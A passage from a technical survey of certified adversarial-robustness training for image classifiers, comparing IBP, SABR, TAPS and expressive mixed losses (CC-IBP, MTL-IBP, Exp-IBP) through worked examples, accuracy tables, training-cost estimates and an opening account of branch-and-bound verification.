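| 2 | 70.74% | 57.39% | 40.24% | 47.28% | 33.12% | 28.94% |
| 3 | 71.88% | 58.23% | 34.41% | 48.76% | 33.12% | 29.14% |
| 4 | 72.45% | 59.47% | 31.88% | 50.19% | 34.35% | 29.14% |
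| 5 | 75.09% | 61.56% | 24.36% | 50.20% | 33.72% | 28.83% |
| 6 | 75.40% | 61.11% | 24.90% | 51.03% | 34.44% | 29.97% |

At 2/255, natural accuracy rises steadily as the attack covers more of the network. Certified accuracy under MN-BaB also rises, almost without interruption, up to five ReLU layers. Certified accuracy under IBP keeps falling for the same networks, so the gain depends on a strong verifier. The first row is a fairer baseline for IBP training than the published figures because it uses the same verifier. Compared with that baseline, TAPS gains 5.4 points in certified accuracy at 2/255 and half a point at 8/255.

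At 8/255, putting one ReLU layer in the classifier improves both natural and certified accuracy, but adding a second lowers natural accuracy by 2.5 points and certified accuracy by two. As more layers are added, natural accuracy recovers and eventually passes its earlier level, but certified accuracy never does. Mao and colleagues suspect that the IBP factor begins to dominate training and that larger classifiers make the loss harder to optimise.

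They found some evidence for the second explanation by measuring TAPS accuracy with a different split from the one used in training. If training works well, the network trained with a given split should score highest on that split. This was true at 2/255, but at 8/255 the network trained with one ReLU layer in the classifier scored highest on every split, so training had failed to properly minimise even the other networks' own losses.

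On handwritten digits at ε = 0.3, certified accuracy was also highest with one ReLU layer in the classifier, although natural accuracy rose from 97.94% to 98.88% with six. At ε = 0.1, three layers worked best. On TinyImageNet, moving from one layer to two barely changed TAPS's certified accuracy, but lowered natural accuracy by 1.3 points and tripled training time.

### Attack strength and training time

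The latent attack does not need to be strong. On handwritten digits at ε = 0.3, a single step from a single start gave 98.22% natural and 93.36% certified accuracy, better than IBP training. Twenty steps gave the published result of 97.94% and 93.62%, and 100 steps with three starts gave 97.99% and 93.55%. More steps tend to raise certified accuracy slightly and lower natural accuracy, as expected if a stronger attack raises the loss and so regularises more. The pattern is irregular, though, and five steps from one start gave only 93.15% certified accuracy, the same as IBP. All these networks had one ReLU layer in the classifier, so the test does not show whether larger classifiers need stronger attacks.

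The number of classes matters more for the cost. In their later benchmark, Mao and colleagues estimate the time for one TAPS update as

2t + K · (M + 1) · (T − t),

where T is the time for an ordinary update of the whole network, t is the extractor's share of it, K is the number of classes and M is the number of attack steps. STAPS adds (M + 1) · T for SABR's attack on the whole network. Suppose the classifier accounts for a tenth of T and the attack takes eight steps. A TAPS update then takes as long as 11 ordinary updates with ten classes, about the same as SABR, but 182 with TinyImageNet's 200 classes. If the classifier accounts for half of T, even ten classes require 46. Actual times can be much lower, probably because a graphics card can run many small attacks at once.

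The training times in the original appendix show how much the split matters:

| Benchmark | TAPS: ReLU layers in classifier | Hours | STAPS: ReLU layers in classifier | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.1 | 3 | 11.8 | 1 | 5.5 |
| Digits, 0.3 | 1 | 3.4 | 1 | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 5 | 39.2 | 1 | 13.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 1 | 7.5 | 1 | 13.5 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 1 | 85.0 | 2 | 239.3 |

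When their classifiers are the same size, STAPS takes nearly twice as long as TAPS on digits at ε = 0.3 and on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 because of this extra attack. At 2/255, STAPS is three times faster because its classifier has one ReLU layer, while that of TAPS has five. Training STAPS on TinyImageNet took ten days. With one ReLU layer in the classifier, it took about four days, and certified accuracy was only 0.12 points lower, at 22.04%.

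De Palma and colleagues argue that STAPS improves on SABR but is more complex and takes longer to train. However, their comparison of training times lists the TAPS figures as STAPS, which makes STAPS look three times slower than it was at 2/255 and considerably faster than it was at 8/255 and on TinyImageNet.

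## Is a weighted combination of the two losses enough?

SABR and TAPS each combine an attack with bounds by constructing a region, a small input box in SABR and a latent box in TAPS. In *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, De Palma, Bunel and colleagues asked whether such constructions are necessary. They hypothesised that a mixed loss mainly needs one setting that moves it smoothly from the adversarial loss to the IBP loss, and that how it mixes the two matters much less. To test this, they trained networks on plain weighted averages, which are about the simplest losses with this property.

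### What makes a loss expressive

De Palma, Bunel and colleagues call a loss expressive if it depends on a number α between 0 and 1, the over-approximation coefficient, and meets three conditions for every network and input:

1. At α = 0 it equals the adversarial loss, and at α = 1 it equals the IBP loss.
2. For every α in between, it is at least the adversarial loss and at most the IBP loss.
3. It is continuous in α and never falls as α rises.

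The second condition follows from the other two. The definition does not require the loss to be close to the worst-case loss, but some α always gives the worst-case loss exactly, because the loss is continuous in α and the worst-case loss lies between its values at the two ends. That α differs between images and changes with every weight update, while training uses the same α throughout.

Several earlier methods cannot move continuously from the adversarial loss to the IBP loss. IBP-R becomes adversarial training when the weight of its penalty is zero, but increasing the weight never turns its loss into the IBP loss. TAPS changes its loss in steps because its split can move only one layer at a time. Gowal and colleagues' weighting ends at the IBP loss but starts from the loss on the unchanged image rather than the adversarial loss.

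SABR meets the criterion if it omits ReLU shrinking, with λ in the role of α. The proof only has to show that the small box keeps all its points as λ grows. Suppose the attack moves one coordinate by t > 0.

- While t is at most (1 − λ)ε, the box covers changes from t − λε to t + λε, so both ends move outwards as λ grows.
- After that, the upper end stays at ε and the lower end is (1 − 2λ)ε, which keeps falling.

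Negative t works the same way. Interval arithmetic never gives a tighter bound for a larger box, and the bounds vary continuously with the box's endpoints. The loss therefore rises continuously with λ.

### Three weighted averages

For each wrong class i, let a_i be the logit difference at the attack point and u_i be IBP's upper bound on that difference over the full box. The three losses average different quantities.

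CC-IBP, named after "convex combination", averages the logit differences before computing the cross-entropy:

CC-IBP = ln(1 + Σ exp((1 − α)·a_i + α·u_i)), summed over the wrong classes.

MTL-IBP, named after "multi-task learning", averages the losses themselves:

MTL-IBP = (1 − α)·(adversarial loss) + α·(IBP loss).

Exp-IBP averages the logarithms of the losses, which amounts to multiplying powers of them:

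Exp-IBP = (adversarial loss)^(1 − α) · (IBP loss)^α.

All three are expressive. The attack point lies inside the box, so u_i is at least a_i and the IBP loss is at least the adversarial loss. Shifting weight from the attack to the bound therefore never lowers any of the averages.

In the two-input example from the first section, an attack that finds (1, 1) gives a logit difference of −3, and IBP's bound is +1. At α = 0.25, CC-IBP averages these to

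0.75 · (−3) + 0.25 · 1 = −2,

so its loss is ln(1 + e⁻²) = 0.127. MTL-IBP instead averages the losses, 0.049 and 1.313, which gives 0.365. Exp-IBP raises them to the powers 0.75 and 0.25 and multiplies the results, which gives 0.111. The table shows how each loss changes with α.

| α | CC-IBP | MTL-IBP | Exp-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.049 | 0.049 | 0.049 |
| 0.01 | 0.051 | 0.061 | 0.050 |
| 0.25 | 0.127 | 0.365 | 0.111 |
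| 0.5 | 0.313 | 0.681 | 0.253 |
| 0.75 | 0.693 | 0.997 | 0.576 |
| 1 | 1.313 | 1.313 | 1.313 |

The losses in the table are never below the worst-case loss of 0.049, because the attack found the worst input. If PGD gets stuck where d = −5, the losses at α = 0.25 are 0.030 for CC-IBP, 0.333 for MTL-IBP and 0.025 for Exp-IBP. Only the MTL-IBP loss is then above the worst-case loss.

The CC-IBP column matches the SABR losses for the same values of λ because the IBP bound of this small network happens to grow linearly with the size of SABR's box. SABR's bound is 4λ − 3, and CC-IBP's average is 4α − 3. In networks trained on bounds, the radii grow faster than linearly with the size of the box, so SABR's bound tends to be lower than CC-IBP's when λ = α.

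CC-IBP is still closely related to SABR, which shrinks the box at the start of the network. De Palma showed in 2026 that, if the last layer is linear, CC-IBP is equivalent to shrinking the box at the input to that layer instead. Each interval shrinks towards its value at the attack point until a fraction α of its width is left, and IBP then bounds the last layer as usual. In the example, the last layer takes two inputs, each between 0 and 2, and the attack at (1, 1) gives them the values 0 and 2. At α = 0.25, the intervals shrink to 0 to 0.5 and 1.5 to 2, so the bound is 2 · 0.5 + 2 − 5 = −2, as before.

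### Which loss is largest

At the same α, MTL-IBP is never smaller than the other two. The cross-entropy is a convex function of the logit differences, so its value at an average of two points is at most the average of its values at those points. This gives

CC-IBP ≤ MTL-IBP.

A weighted geometric mean of two positive numbers never exceeds their weighted arithmetic mean, so

Exp-IBP ≤ MTL-IBP.

Either CC-IBP or Exp-IBP can give the larger loss. With two classes, the CC-IBP loss is always at least as large as the Exp-IBP loss, because the logarithm of the cross-entropy is concave in the logit difference. With more classes, the Exp-IBP loss can be larger. For example, suppose the logit differences are 1 and −3 at the attack point, and IBP's bound is 1 for both. At α = 0.5, the CC-IBP loss is 1.41, the Exp-IBP loss is 1.57 and the MTL-IBP loss is 1.59.

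These inequalities mean that a given α usually puts more emphasis on the bounds in MTL-IBP than in CC-IBP. They do not rank the methods, because each has its own α.

### Images that already resist the attack

The MTL-IBP and CC-IBP losses differ most on an image that the attack fails to break but IBP cannot certify. In the example at α = 0.25, lowering IBP's bound by a small amount reduces the MTL-IBP loss by 0.183 times that amount, but the CC-IBP loss by only 0.030 times that amount.

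Now suppose the network improves until the logit difference at the attack point is −10, while IBP's bound stays at +1. The factor for MTL-IBP is still 0.183, because its IBP term does not depend on the attack. The factor for CC-IBP falls to 0.0002, because the averaged logit difference is now −7.25, where the cross-entropy is almost flat. Exp-IBP behaves like CC-IBP, because a very small adversarial loss makes the whole product small.

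MTL-IBP continues to tighten the bounds on images that already resist the attack, while CC-IBP and Exp-IBP focus more on images that are still vulnerable. An argument for MTL-IBP is that only a robust image can be certified, and tightening its bounds may help the verifier certify it. An argument for CC-IBP and Exp-IBP is that a branch-and-bound verifier can often prove robustness with loose bounds, in which case tightening them further may only reduce natural accuracy.

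The same α also weights the bound differently in the two methods. CC-IBP always splits the gradient between the bound and the attack in the ratio α to 1 − α, so the bound gets a quarter at α = 0.25. In MTL-IBP, the bound gets 84% of the gradient in the original example, because the cross-entropy is much steeper at +1 than at −3. MTL-IBP therefore needs a smaller α to put the same emphasis on the bound whenever the bounds are loose.

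### Cheap attacks

De Palma, Bunel and colleagues used a single-step attack on most benchmarks. It starts at a random point in the box, takes a step of 10ε and clips the result to the box. The box is 2ε wide, so every coordinate with a nonzero gradient lands on the box's boundary.

In the example, suppose this attack starts at (0.2, 0.1). Only x2 affects d there, so the step ends at (0.2, 1), where d = −3.8, 0.8 below the true maximum. CC-IBP at α = 0.25 raises this value to −2.6, which is above the maximum again, so the IBP part can compensate for a weak attack.

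Training against single-step attacks can cause catastrophic overfitting, in which a network still resists the single-step attack but suddenly loses almost all its resistance to multi-step attacks. In *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024) point out that the original results show no sign of this and barely changed when a more effective single-step attack was used. But it was unclear whether the IBP term had prevented catastrophic overfitting or whether these training settings would have avoided it anyway.

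The exception is CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where the attack takes eight steps and may change each coordinate by up to 4.2/255, the same enlarged radius as in IBP-R. IBP still bounds the network over a radius of 2/255.

Strictly speaking, the enlarged attack breaks the definition of an expressive loss, because the attack point can lie outside the box that IBP bounds. In the example, enlarging the attack's box by the same factor of 2.1 lets the attack reach (2.1, 2.1), where d = 3.6, above IBP's bound of +1. The adversarial loss then exceeds the IBP loss, so raising α lowers the mixed loss. This should be less common on real networks trained with a small α, because their IBP bounds are very loose.

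### Training cost

All three losses need the same computations. Using the same count as for SABR, an M-step attack takes about as long as M ordinary updates, evaluating the network at the attack point takes one more, and computing the IBP bounds takes two, for a total of M + 3. With a single-step attack, an update therefore takes about twice as long as in plain IBP training, and with eight steps it takes five or six times as long. The number of classes barely affects the training time, unlike in TAPS.

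The networks train for 160 epochs on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and on TinyImageNet, 260 epochs on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and 80 epochs on 64 × 64 ImageNet, which has nearly 1.3 million training images. When De Palma repeated these schedules in 2026, training took from about five hours on CIFAR-10 to about four days on ImageNet, with each run on a single graphics card. Some of these runs included an extra loss term. Training with STAPS had taken ten days on TinyImageNet.

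### Results and reruns

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CC-IBP reached 80.09% natural and 63.78% certified accuracy, compared with 79.76% and 62.98% for STAPS. The gain was much larger on TinyImageNet, where CC-IBP reached 38.61% and 26.39%, compared with 28.98% and 22.16% for STAPS. On 64 × 64 ImageNet at 1/255, Exp-IBP reached 22.73% natural and 13.30% certified accuracy. Its certified accuracy was more than twice the 6.13% that Gowal and colleagues obtained with IBP.

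Much of the lead that De Palma, Bunel and colleagues' losses had over earlier mixed losses came from tuning. When they also retuned SABR, it matched their losses. This weakens the case that weighted averages are better than small boxes, but it fits their hypothesis, because SABR is expressive too.

De Palma later trained four of the methods with the same code and certified them with the same verifier. The table gives average natural accuracy, then average certified accuracy, over six runs for CC-IBP and four for each of the others.

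| Training | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC-IBP | 79.83% / 63.51% | 54.13% / 34.89% | 41.31% / 26.45% |
| MTL-IBP | 79.87% / 63.21% | 54.22% / 35.06% | 41.20% / 26.37% |
| SABR | 79.38% / 63.54% | 52.34% / 35.16% | 41.13% / 26.46% |
| IBP-R | 79.55% / 60.84% | – | 41.10% / 25.95% |

The certified accuracies of the three expressive losses are within 0.35 points of each other on every benchmark, and their 95% confidence intervals overlap. The only clear difference is at 8/255, where SABR's natural accuracy is almost two points lower than that of the other two. The formula may not be the cause, because SABR used λ = 0.7, while Kaulen and colleagues got their highest natural accuracy with λ at about 0.3.

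IBP-R is the only method in the table without an expressive loss, so comparing it with the others is a rough test of the hypothesis. At 2/255 its certified accuracy is more than two points below the others'. On TinyImageNet it is only about half a point behind, and the confidence intervals overlap. De Palma left it out at 8/255 because it had done much worse there in earlier work.

So expressivity seems to matter least where the best loss is close to adversarial training. IBP-R can get close to adversarial training, but at 8/255 the best networks need a loss much closer to IBP, which its penalty does not provide. The evidence does not show that all three conditions in the definition are necessary. The original SABR networks at 2/255 used ReLU shrinking, so their loss would be below the IBP loss even at λ = 1. The enlarged attack breaks the ordering of the losses. Both still gave good results,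 so a loss that can be adjusted over most of the range may be enough.

### Choosing α

De Palma, Bunel and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with different values of α. At a perturbation radius of 2/255, the best values for CC-IBP and MTL-IBP were between about 0.001 and 0.01. At 8/255, they were near 0.5. A researcher who tried only 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and so on would miss the best networks at the smaller radius.

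Even a weight of 1% or less on the bounds has an effect, because a network trained this way has very loose bounds. If IBP's bound on a logit difference is 200 and the value at the attack point is −2, then CC-IBP at α = 0.01 gives 0.02, which turns a confidently correct prediction into an undecided one.

De Palma used these coefficients in the reruns:

| Training | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
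|---|---|---|---|
| CC-IBP (α) | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.003 |
| MTL-IBP (α) | 0.004 | 0.5 | 0.002 |
| SABR (λ) | 0.01 | 0.7 | 0.004 |

The differences between the rows mostly agree with the mathematics. MTL-IBP emphasizes loose bounds more than CC-IBP does at the same α, and it has the smaller coefficient on two of the three benchmarks. SABR's bound grows slowly at first as its box expands, and its coefficient is at least as large as CC-IBP's on all three benchmarks.

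The coefficient also affects how many robust images remain uncertified. With CC-IBP at 2/255, where α is 0.01, 69.03% of images withstood AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, but the verifier certified only 63.51%. At 8/255, where α is 0.5, the gap was just over one percentage point. The radius also differs, so α is not the only possible cause.

On TinyImageNet and ImageNet, De Palma chose a smaller α than in the original work. For CC-IBP on TinyImageNet, natural accuracy rose from 38.61% to 41.31%, and certified accuracy hardly changed. Kaulen and colleagues also say a smaller α is one of the main reasons their MTL-IBP networks on TinyImageNet outperform earlier ones.

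On ImageNet, CC-IBP averaged 26.41% natural and 13.56% certified accuracy at α = 0.005, compared with the 22.73% and 13.30% originally reported for Exp-IBP. The comparison is not exact because the new network also had 1,024 units instead of 512 in the layer just before the output. Still, it suggests that Exp-IBP's original result depended little on its formula.

Exp-IBP was much more sensitive to α than the other two, so small changes in α could produce very different networks. The likely reason is how the incentive to tighten the bounds changes during training. Suppose the adversarial loss is 1 and α is 0.1. If the IBP loss is a million, lowering it by 1% reduces the MTL-IBP loss by 1,000. Once the IBP loss has fallen to 10, lowering it by another 1% reduces the MTL-IBP loss by only 0.01. The incentive fades as the bounds tighten, so MTL-IBP training tends to settle at a moderate level of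 tightness.

With Exp-IBP, the same two reductions lower the loss by 0.004 and 0.0013. The incentive to tighten the bounds hardly fades, so training may keep tightening them until something else stops it. A slightly smaller α may then not start this tightening at all.

### Deeper networks

This slow change in the incentive can also be an advantage. In their study of empirical robustness, De Palma and colleagues trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255. They followed common practice for fast adversarial training, without the gradual increase in ε or the gradient clipping that certified training normally uses. The IBP loss is enormous at the start of such training, and plain IBP training does not work.

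When MTL-IBP and Exp-IBP were tuned to maximise the accuracy that IBP itself could certify, Exp-IBP reached almost 20%, while MTL-IBP stayed near zero at every setting tried.

To find the cause, they plotted both losses on two toy networks, one shallow and one deep, in which a single weight controls the size of the IBP bounds. On the deep network, no value of α worked well for MTL-IBP. With a large α, the loss exploded along with the bounds, and with a small α, it became almost identical to the adversarial loss before the bounds were tight. Exp-IBP avoided both problems. The numbers above show the same conflict. To keep MTL-IBP near 2 when the IBP loss is a million, α has to be about one in a million, but then an IBP loss of 10 adds only 0.00001. Exp-IBP at α = 0.1 is 4.0 when the IBP loss is a million and 1.3 when it is 10.

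On the shallow toy network, MTL-IBP could be tuned to behave much like Exp-IBP. De Palma and colleagues believe this explains why the formulas give such similar results in ordinary certified training, where a shallow network, a special initialisation and a slow warmup keep the bounds from becoming very large.

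## Do mixed losses work because they estimate the worst case better?

CC-IBP, MTL-IBP and SABR combine attacks and bounds in different ways, yet they reach almost the same accuracy once tuned. Researchers have proposed two explanations of why such losses work. Müller and colleagues, who introduced SABR, and Mao and colleagues, who introduced TAPS, argue that a mixed loss is a closer estimate of the worst-case loss. IBP bounds understate how robust a network is, so training on them devotes capacity to robustness that the network already has. A closer estimate frees that capacity for accurate predictions.

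De Palma and colleagues argue that a loss needs to be expressive rather than close to the worst-case loss, and that the best α need not be the one that gives the best estimate of it.

If the first explanation is right, the best α brings the training loss closest to the worst-case loss, and methods with more accurate estimates should produce better networks. If the second is right, the best α may give a loss clearly above or below the worst-case loss, and different losses should do about equally well once tuned.

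### Exact errors on a small network

Measuring the error of an estimate requires the exact worst case, so Mao and colleagues used a small convolutional network, CNN3, which they trained on handwritten digits with TAPS. For every test image, they used mixed-integer programming to compute the highest logit difference that any permitted change can produce. This method describes the network with linear constraints plus an on/off variable for each unstable ReLU, and searches over these variables until it has proved that no higher value exists.

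They then compared this value with four estimates: IBP, PGD with 50 steps and three restarts, SABR with λ = 0.4, and TAPS. IBP's errors were all overestimates, and PGD can only underestimate. SABR's mean error was a sixth of IBP's, and TAPS's was about a thirtieth. TAPS also had the smallest mean absolute error and the smallest variance, so its low mean error is not just the result of large errors cancelling out. The ranking was the same on networks trained with other methods, so it does not depend on using a TAPS-trained network, which might favour the TAPS estimate. Natural and certified accuracy on CNN3 improved in the same order, from IBP to SABR to TAPS.

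These errors are measured in logit differences, which only roughly indicate errors in the loss. With two classes, estimating +5 instead of +4 raises the cross-entropy by almost 1, while estimating −4 instead of −5 raises it by only 0.01. Most digits have clearly negative logit differences, so most of the measured errors would hardly affect training.

The experiment also cannot separate the two explanations. Going from IBP to SABR to TAPS makes the estimate more accurate but also weakens the pressure to shrink loose bounds, and either change could have improved the networks.

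On larger networks, the ranking of methods by the accuracy of their estimates no longer matches their ranking by results. In the original experiments on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, TAPS did worse than SABR. CNN7 is too large for an exact solver to check the estimates, so TAPS may not give the better estimate there.

TAPS also trains on a combination, the product of its estimate and the IBP loss. Its estimate is the most accurate of the four, but when Mao and colleagues trained on it without the IBP loss, the network resisted attacks and the verifier certified few images. The verifier needed 817 seconds per image on average, compared with 6.9 seconds for the standard version of TAPS.

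This is possible because the worst-case loss depends only on the function that a network computes, while the difficulty of a proof also depends on the weights that compute that function. The two-layer linear network from the section on over-regularisation first computes x1 + x2 and x1 − x2, then their sum and difference. Its outputs are 2·x1 and 2·x2, which a single layer could compute directly. Both networks have the same worst-case loss on every image, but IBP gives the outputs a radius of 4 in the two-layer network and 2 in the single-layer one. Training on even a perfect estimate of the worst-case loss would therefore not favour the network with the tighter bounds. A stronger verifier could handle both networks easily, but in a deep ReLU network such differences can determine whether branch-and-bound finishes in time.

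### Closer estimates among sound losses

Sound losses provide some independent support for the first explanation. Balauca and colleagues trained networks with three kinds of bounds, first with ordinary gradients and then with gradients of a smoothed loss. The table shows certified accuracy for one of their comparisons, ordered from the loosest bounds to the tightest.

| Bounds | Ordinary gradient | Smoothed loss |
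|---|---|---|
| IBP | 91.23% | 90.46% |
| CROWN-IBP | 88.76% | 90.71% |
| DeepPoly | 90.04% | 91.88% |

With ordinary gradients, the loosest bounds gave the best network, but after smoothing, certified accuracy rose as the bounds got tighter. This agrees with the proof by Jovanović and colleagues that a strictly tighter relaxation could not do worse with a perfect optimiser. A closer estimate can therefore help if gradient descent can use it. But every loss in this comparison overestimates the worst case, so the results do not show whether a loss should equal the worst case, exceed it or fall below it.

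### Comparing gradients

Müller and colleagues compared the gradients of the training loss and the ordinary cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. On unchanged images, the angle between the two gradients was 56° for IBP and 36° for SABR. On attacked images, it was 36° for IBP and 25° for SABR. A training step that lowers the SABR loss is therefore more likely to improve ordinary predictions too than one that lowers the IBP loss, which helps to explain SABR's higher natural accuracy.

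Both explanations predict this, because neither comparison involves the gradient of the worst-case loss. Closer alignment is also not always better. The adversarial loss would by definition be perfectly aligned on attacked images, but networks of this size trained on it alone are practically impossible to certify.

When Müller and colleagues applied IBP to the full box, the SABR-trained network had a much higher loss than the IBP-trained one. At the box sizes used in training, the SABR network had the lower loss, and its loss was closer to the ordinary loss. The tighter DeepPoly bounds greatly reduced the SABR network's loss on the full box but did not reduce the IBP network's. Much of the SABR network's high loss under IBP was therefore due to loose bounds.

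### The best coefficient and the closest estimate

De Palma and colleagues tested the first explanation more directly by varying α and checking whether the network whose training loss was closest to the worst case performed best. They trained CNN7 on 80% of the CIFAR-10 training images with CC-IBP, MTL-IBP and SABR, using five coefficients at each radius, and kept the other 20% for validation.

Because computing the exact worst-case loss is infeasible for CNN7, they approximated it with a branch-and-bound verifier. Such a verifier normally stops once it has determined whether a logit difference can become positive, but they ran it for 15 seconds on each logit difference to tighten the upper bound as far as possible. The branch-and-bound loss is the cross-entropy on these bounds, and it is never below the worst-case loss. With nine wrong classes, this takes more than two minutes per image,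 which is probably why they computed the loss for only the first 100 validation images.

They then selected two coefficients for each loss. One gave the lowest sum of the ordinary loss and the branch-and-bound loss, and the other gave the training loss closest to the branch-and-bound loss. They retrained the selected networks on all the training images and certified them on the test set, with a limit of 600 seconds per image. The table gives natural accuracy followed by certified accuracy.

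| Radius | Loss | α, lowest sum | Accuracy | α, closest estimate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | CC-IBP | 0.01 | 79.95% / 63.70% | 0.003 | 81.93% / 61.12% |
| 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 0.007 | 79.26% / 63.33% | 0.003 | 79.86% / 62.43% |
| 2/255 | SABR | 0.01 | 79.69% / 63.33% | 0.003 | 81.48% / 60.01% |
| 8/255 | CC-IBP | 0.5 | 53.62% / 35.11% | 0.7 | 51.45% / 35.29% |
| 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 0.3 | 57.15% / 33.84% | 0.3 | 57.15% / 33.84% |
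| 8/255 | SABR | 0.4 | 57.23% / 33.47% | 0.7 | 51.95% / 35.01% |

At 2/255, losses that overestimated the branch-and-bound loss produced better networks. Choosing the closest estimate instead lowered certified accuracy by 0.9 to 3.3 points. At 8/255, underestimates did better, but only because the selection criterion also counts natural accuracy. On certified accuracy alone, the closest estimate was slightly better for CC-IBP and 1.5 points better for SABR. For MTL-IBP, both criteria selected 0.3, the smallest coefficient tried at that radius, so a smaller one might have done better.

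The evidence against the first explanation is also stronger at 2/255 because the branch-and-bound loss is an upper bound on the true worst-case loss. A training loss above the branch-and-bound loss, as at 2/255, must exceed the worst-case loss by at least as much. A training loss below the branch-and-bound loss, as at 8/255, could still be above the worst-case loss or equal to it. The underestimates at 8/255 may therefore have been good estimates of the worst-case loss.

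The result at 2/255 has a second complication, because CC-IBP and MTL-IBP normally use attacks with a radius of 4.2/255 there, which can find a higher loss than any permitted change can cause. Some of the overestimate may come from this larger radius, not from the IBP bounds. The study also used only five coefficients per radius and 100 images for the branch-and-bound loss. Using the same images for every network should remove some of the noise. On the full test set, the differences of 2.6 points for CC-IBP and 3.3 points for SABR are larger than the typical variation between training runs.

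### Does the loss have to include the worst input?

The SABR networks in this study provide another test. The other two losses use a larger attack radius at 2/255, so De Palma and colleagues matched it by computing the entire SABR loss for a radius of 4.2/255. With λ = 0.01, if the attack moves a pixel value as far as it can, the small box covers only changes from about 4.12/255 to 4.2/255, all more than twice the largest change the verifier has to check.

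Even so, this network had slightly higher natural and certified accuracy than the original SABR network. De Palma and colleagues conclude that SABR's success does not depend on choosing a part of the permitted region that contains the worst input, which contradicts Müller and colleagues' explanation.

The attack is still important, however. De Palma and colleagues also trained networks using the loss on the unchanged image instead of the adversarial loss. The table gives natural and certified accuracy for CC-IBP.

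| Attack | 2/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.12% / 38.80% | 57.95% / 33.21% |
| Single step | 80.22% / 62.94% | 53.71% / 35.27% |
| Eight steps | 80.09% / 63.78% | 53.12% / 35.17% |

Without an attack, certified accuracy at 2/255 fell by about 25 points, even though the IBP bounds had more weight in that run. So it is not enough for a coefficient to move the loss smoothly up to the IBP loss; the lower end of the range must also be an adversarial loss. But the attack does not have to be accurate. Increasing it from one step to eight improved certified accuracy by less than a point at 2/255 and did not improve it at 8/255. At the larger radius, even removing the attack lowered certified accuracy by only two points, probably because the bounds already have much more weight there.

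### What the trained networks have in common

In their benchmark, Mao and colleagues examined the networks that different training methods produce. One property they measured is fragmentation. A ReLU network is linear as long as no unit switches on or off, so each unit that can switch within the box divides it into more linear pieces. They made 50 random changes to each image within the perturbation radius and counted the units that switched. This can miss some units, so it gives a minimum, while IBP bounds give a maximum. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the shares were:

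| Training | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.97% | 1.26% |
| TAPS | 1.00% | 1.68% |
| CROWN-IBP | 1.16% | 1.69% |
| STAPS | 1.32% | 2.64% |
| SABR | 1.37% | 2.82% |
| MTL-IBP | 1.53% | 3.42% |

All six methods leave very few units that can switch. An attack then has fewer linear pieces to search, which may be why a single step is often enough. Attacks and bounds both tend to be more accurate on a network with little fragmentation, so the accuracy of an estimate is partly a result of training. Therefore, even if a mixed loss closely matches the worst case at the end of training, this does not prove that the match produced the good network.

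The three methods with the most switching units, MTL-IBP, SABR and STAPS, also have the highest certified accuracy in the benchmark at this radius. This suggests that the best networks are those that training regularises less. The results on propagation tightness at small radii suggest the same. According to earlier work by Mao and colleagues, tightness depends mainly on the size of the box that training propagates, not on the radius to be certified. SABR's λ controls that size directly.

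Mao and colleagues concluded that mixed losses do not fully solve the problem of inactive units at large radii. TAPS and MTL-IBP keep more units active than IBP on handwritten digits, but the researchers found that no certified training method kept more units active at the larger radius on CIFAR-10.

The networks also fail on many of the same images. For each of the 10,000 test digits, Mao and colleagues counted how many of six networks, each trained with a different method, could be certified. They compared these counts with those expected if the networks failed independently.

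| Radius | | Certified for none | For one to five | For all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Observed | 93 | 164 | 9,743 |
| | Expected | 0 | 938 | 9,062 |
| 0.3 | Observed | 452 | 368 | 9,180 |
| | Expected | 0 | 3,184 | 6,816 |

At ε = 0.3, the average network fails on about 619 images, so the 452 shared failures make up nearly three quarters of its total. The six methods include IBP and CROWN-IBP, so sound and mixed losses fail on largely the same digits. Attacks break about nine in ten of the uncertified images at this radius, so even a more precise verifier could not certify most of them. Mao and colleagues found similar overlap on other datasets and architectures. They suggest that some images are intrinsically harder, and that introducing images in order of difficulty might improve training.

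### Which explanation fits better

The evidence favours the second explanation, most clearly at 2/255, where the closest estimate gave lower certified accuracy for all three losses. The small gap between the losses at that radius also supports it. They differed by less than 0.4 points in certified accuracy when De Palma and colleagues chose α by the lowest sum. The first explanation is still partly right, because IBP overestimates the worst case so much that moving the loss closer to the true value usually helps, but the loss closest to that value is not necessarily the best.

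However, the second explanation describes which losses work but not why. It does not predict that the best α for CC-IBP is about 0.01 at one radius and 0.5 at another, so researchers must still find these values by training many networks.

A likely reason is that the IBP term makes the network easier to certify, a property the worst-case loss does not measure, and that the resulting drop in natural accuracy depends on the radius. For CC-IBP at 2/255, raising α from 0.003 to 0.01 raised certified accuracy by 2.6 points and lowered natural accuracy by 2.0 points. At 8/255, raising α from 0.5 to 0.7 raised certified accuracy by only 0.2 points and lowered natural accuracy by 2.2 points. This would explain why overestimating the worst-case loss was worthwhile at the smaller radius but not at the larger one. Repeating the study on CNN3, where an exact solver can compute the true worst case, would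 test this without relying on the branch-and-bound loss.

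## How are these networks verified, and what does it cost?

A network trained on a mixed loss usually has loose IBP bounds, so proving that it is robust takes a stronger verifier. De Palma and colleagues report an extreme case in which IBP certified none of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images for their CC-IBP network at 2/255, while branch-and-bound certified 63.78%. Branch-and-bound needs a lot of computation, and verifying a network can take longer than training it.

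### Bounding with lines

Branch-and-bound usually relies on linear relaxations, which enclose each unstable ReLU between two lines. If the input z of an unstable ReLU lies between l and u, then

m·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l), for any slope m from 0 to 1.

The verifier bounds a logit difference by working backwards from the output, replacing each ReLU with one of these lines until the expression contains only pixel values. This expression is linear, so its maximum over the box can be computed directly from its coefficients.

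In the two-input example from the first section, the inputs to the first two ReLUs lie between −2 and 2. The upper lines are therefore

h1 ≤ ½(x1 + x2) + 1, h2 ≤ ½(x1 − x2) + 1.

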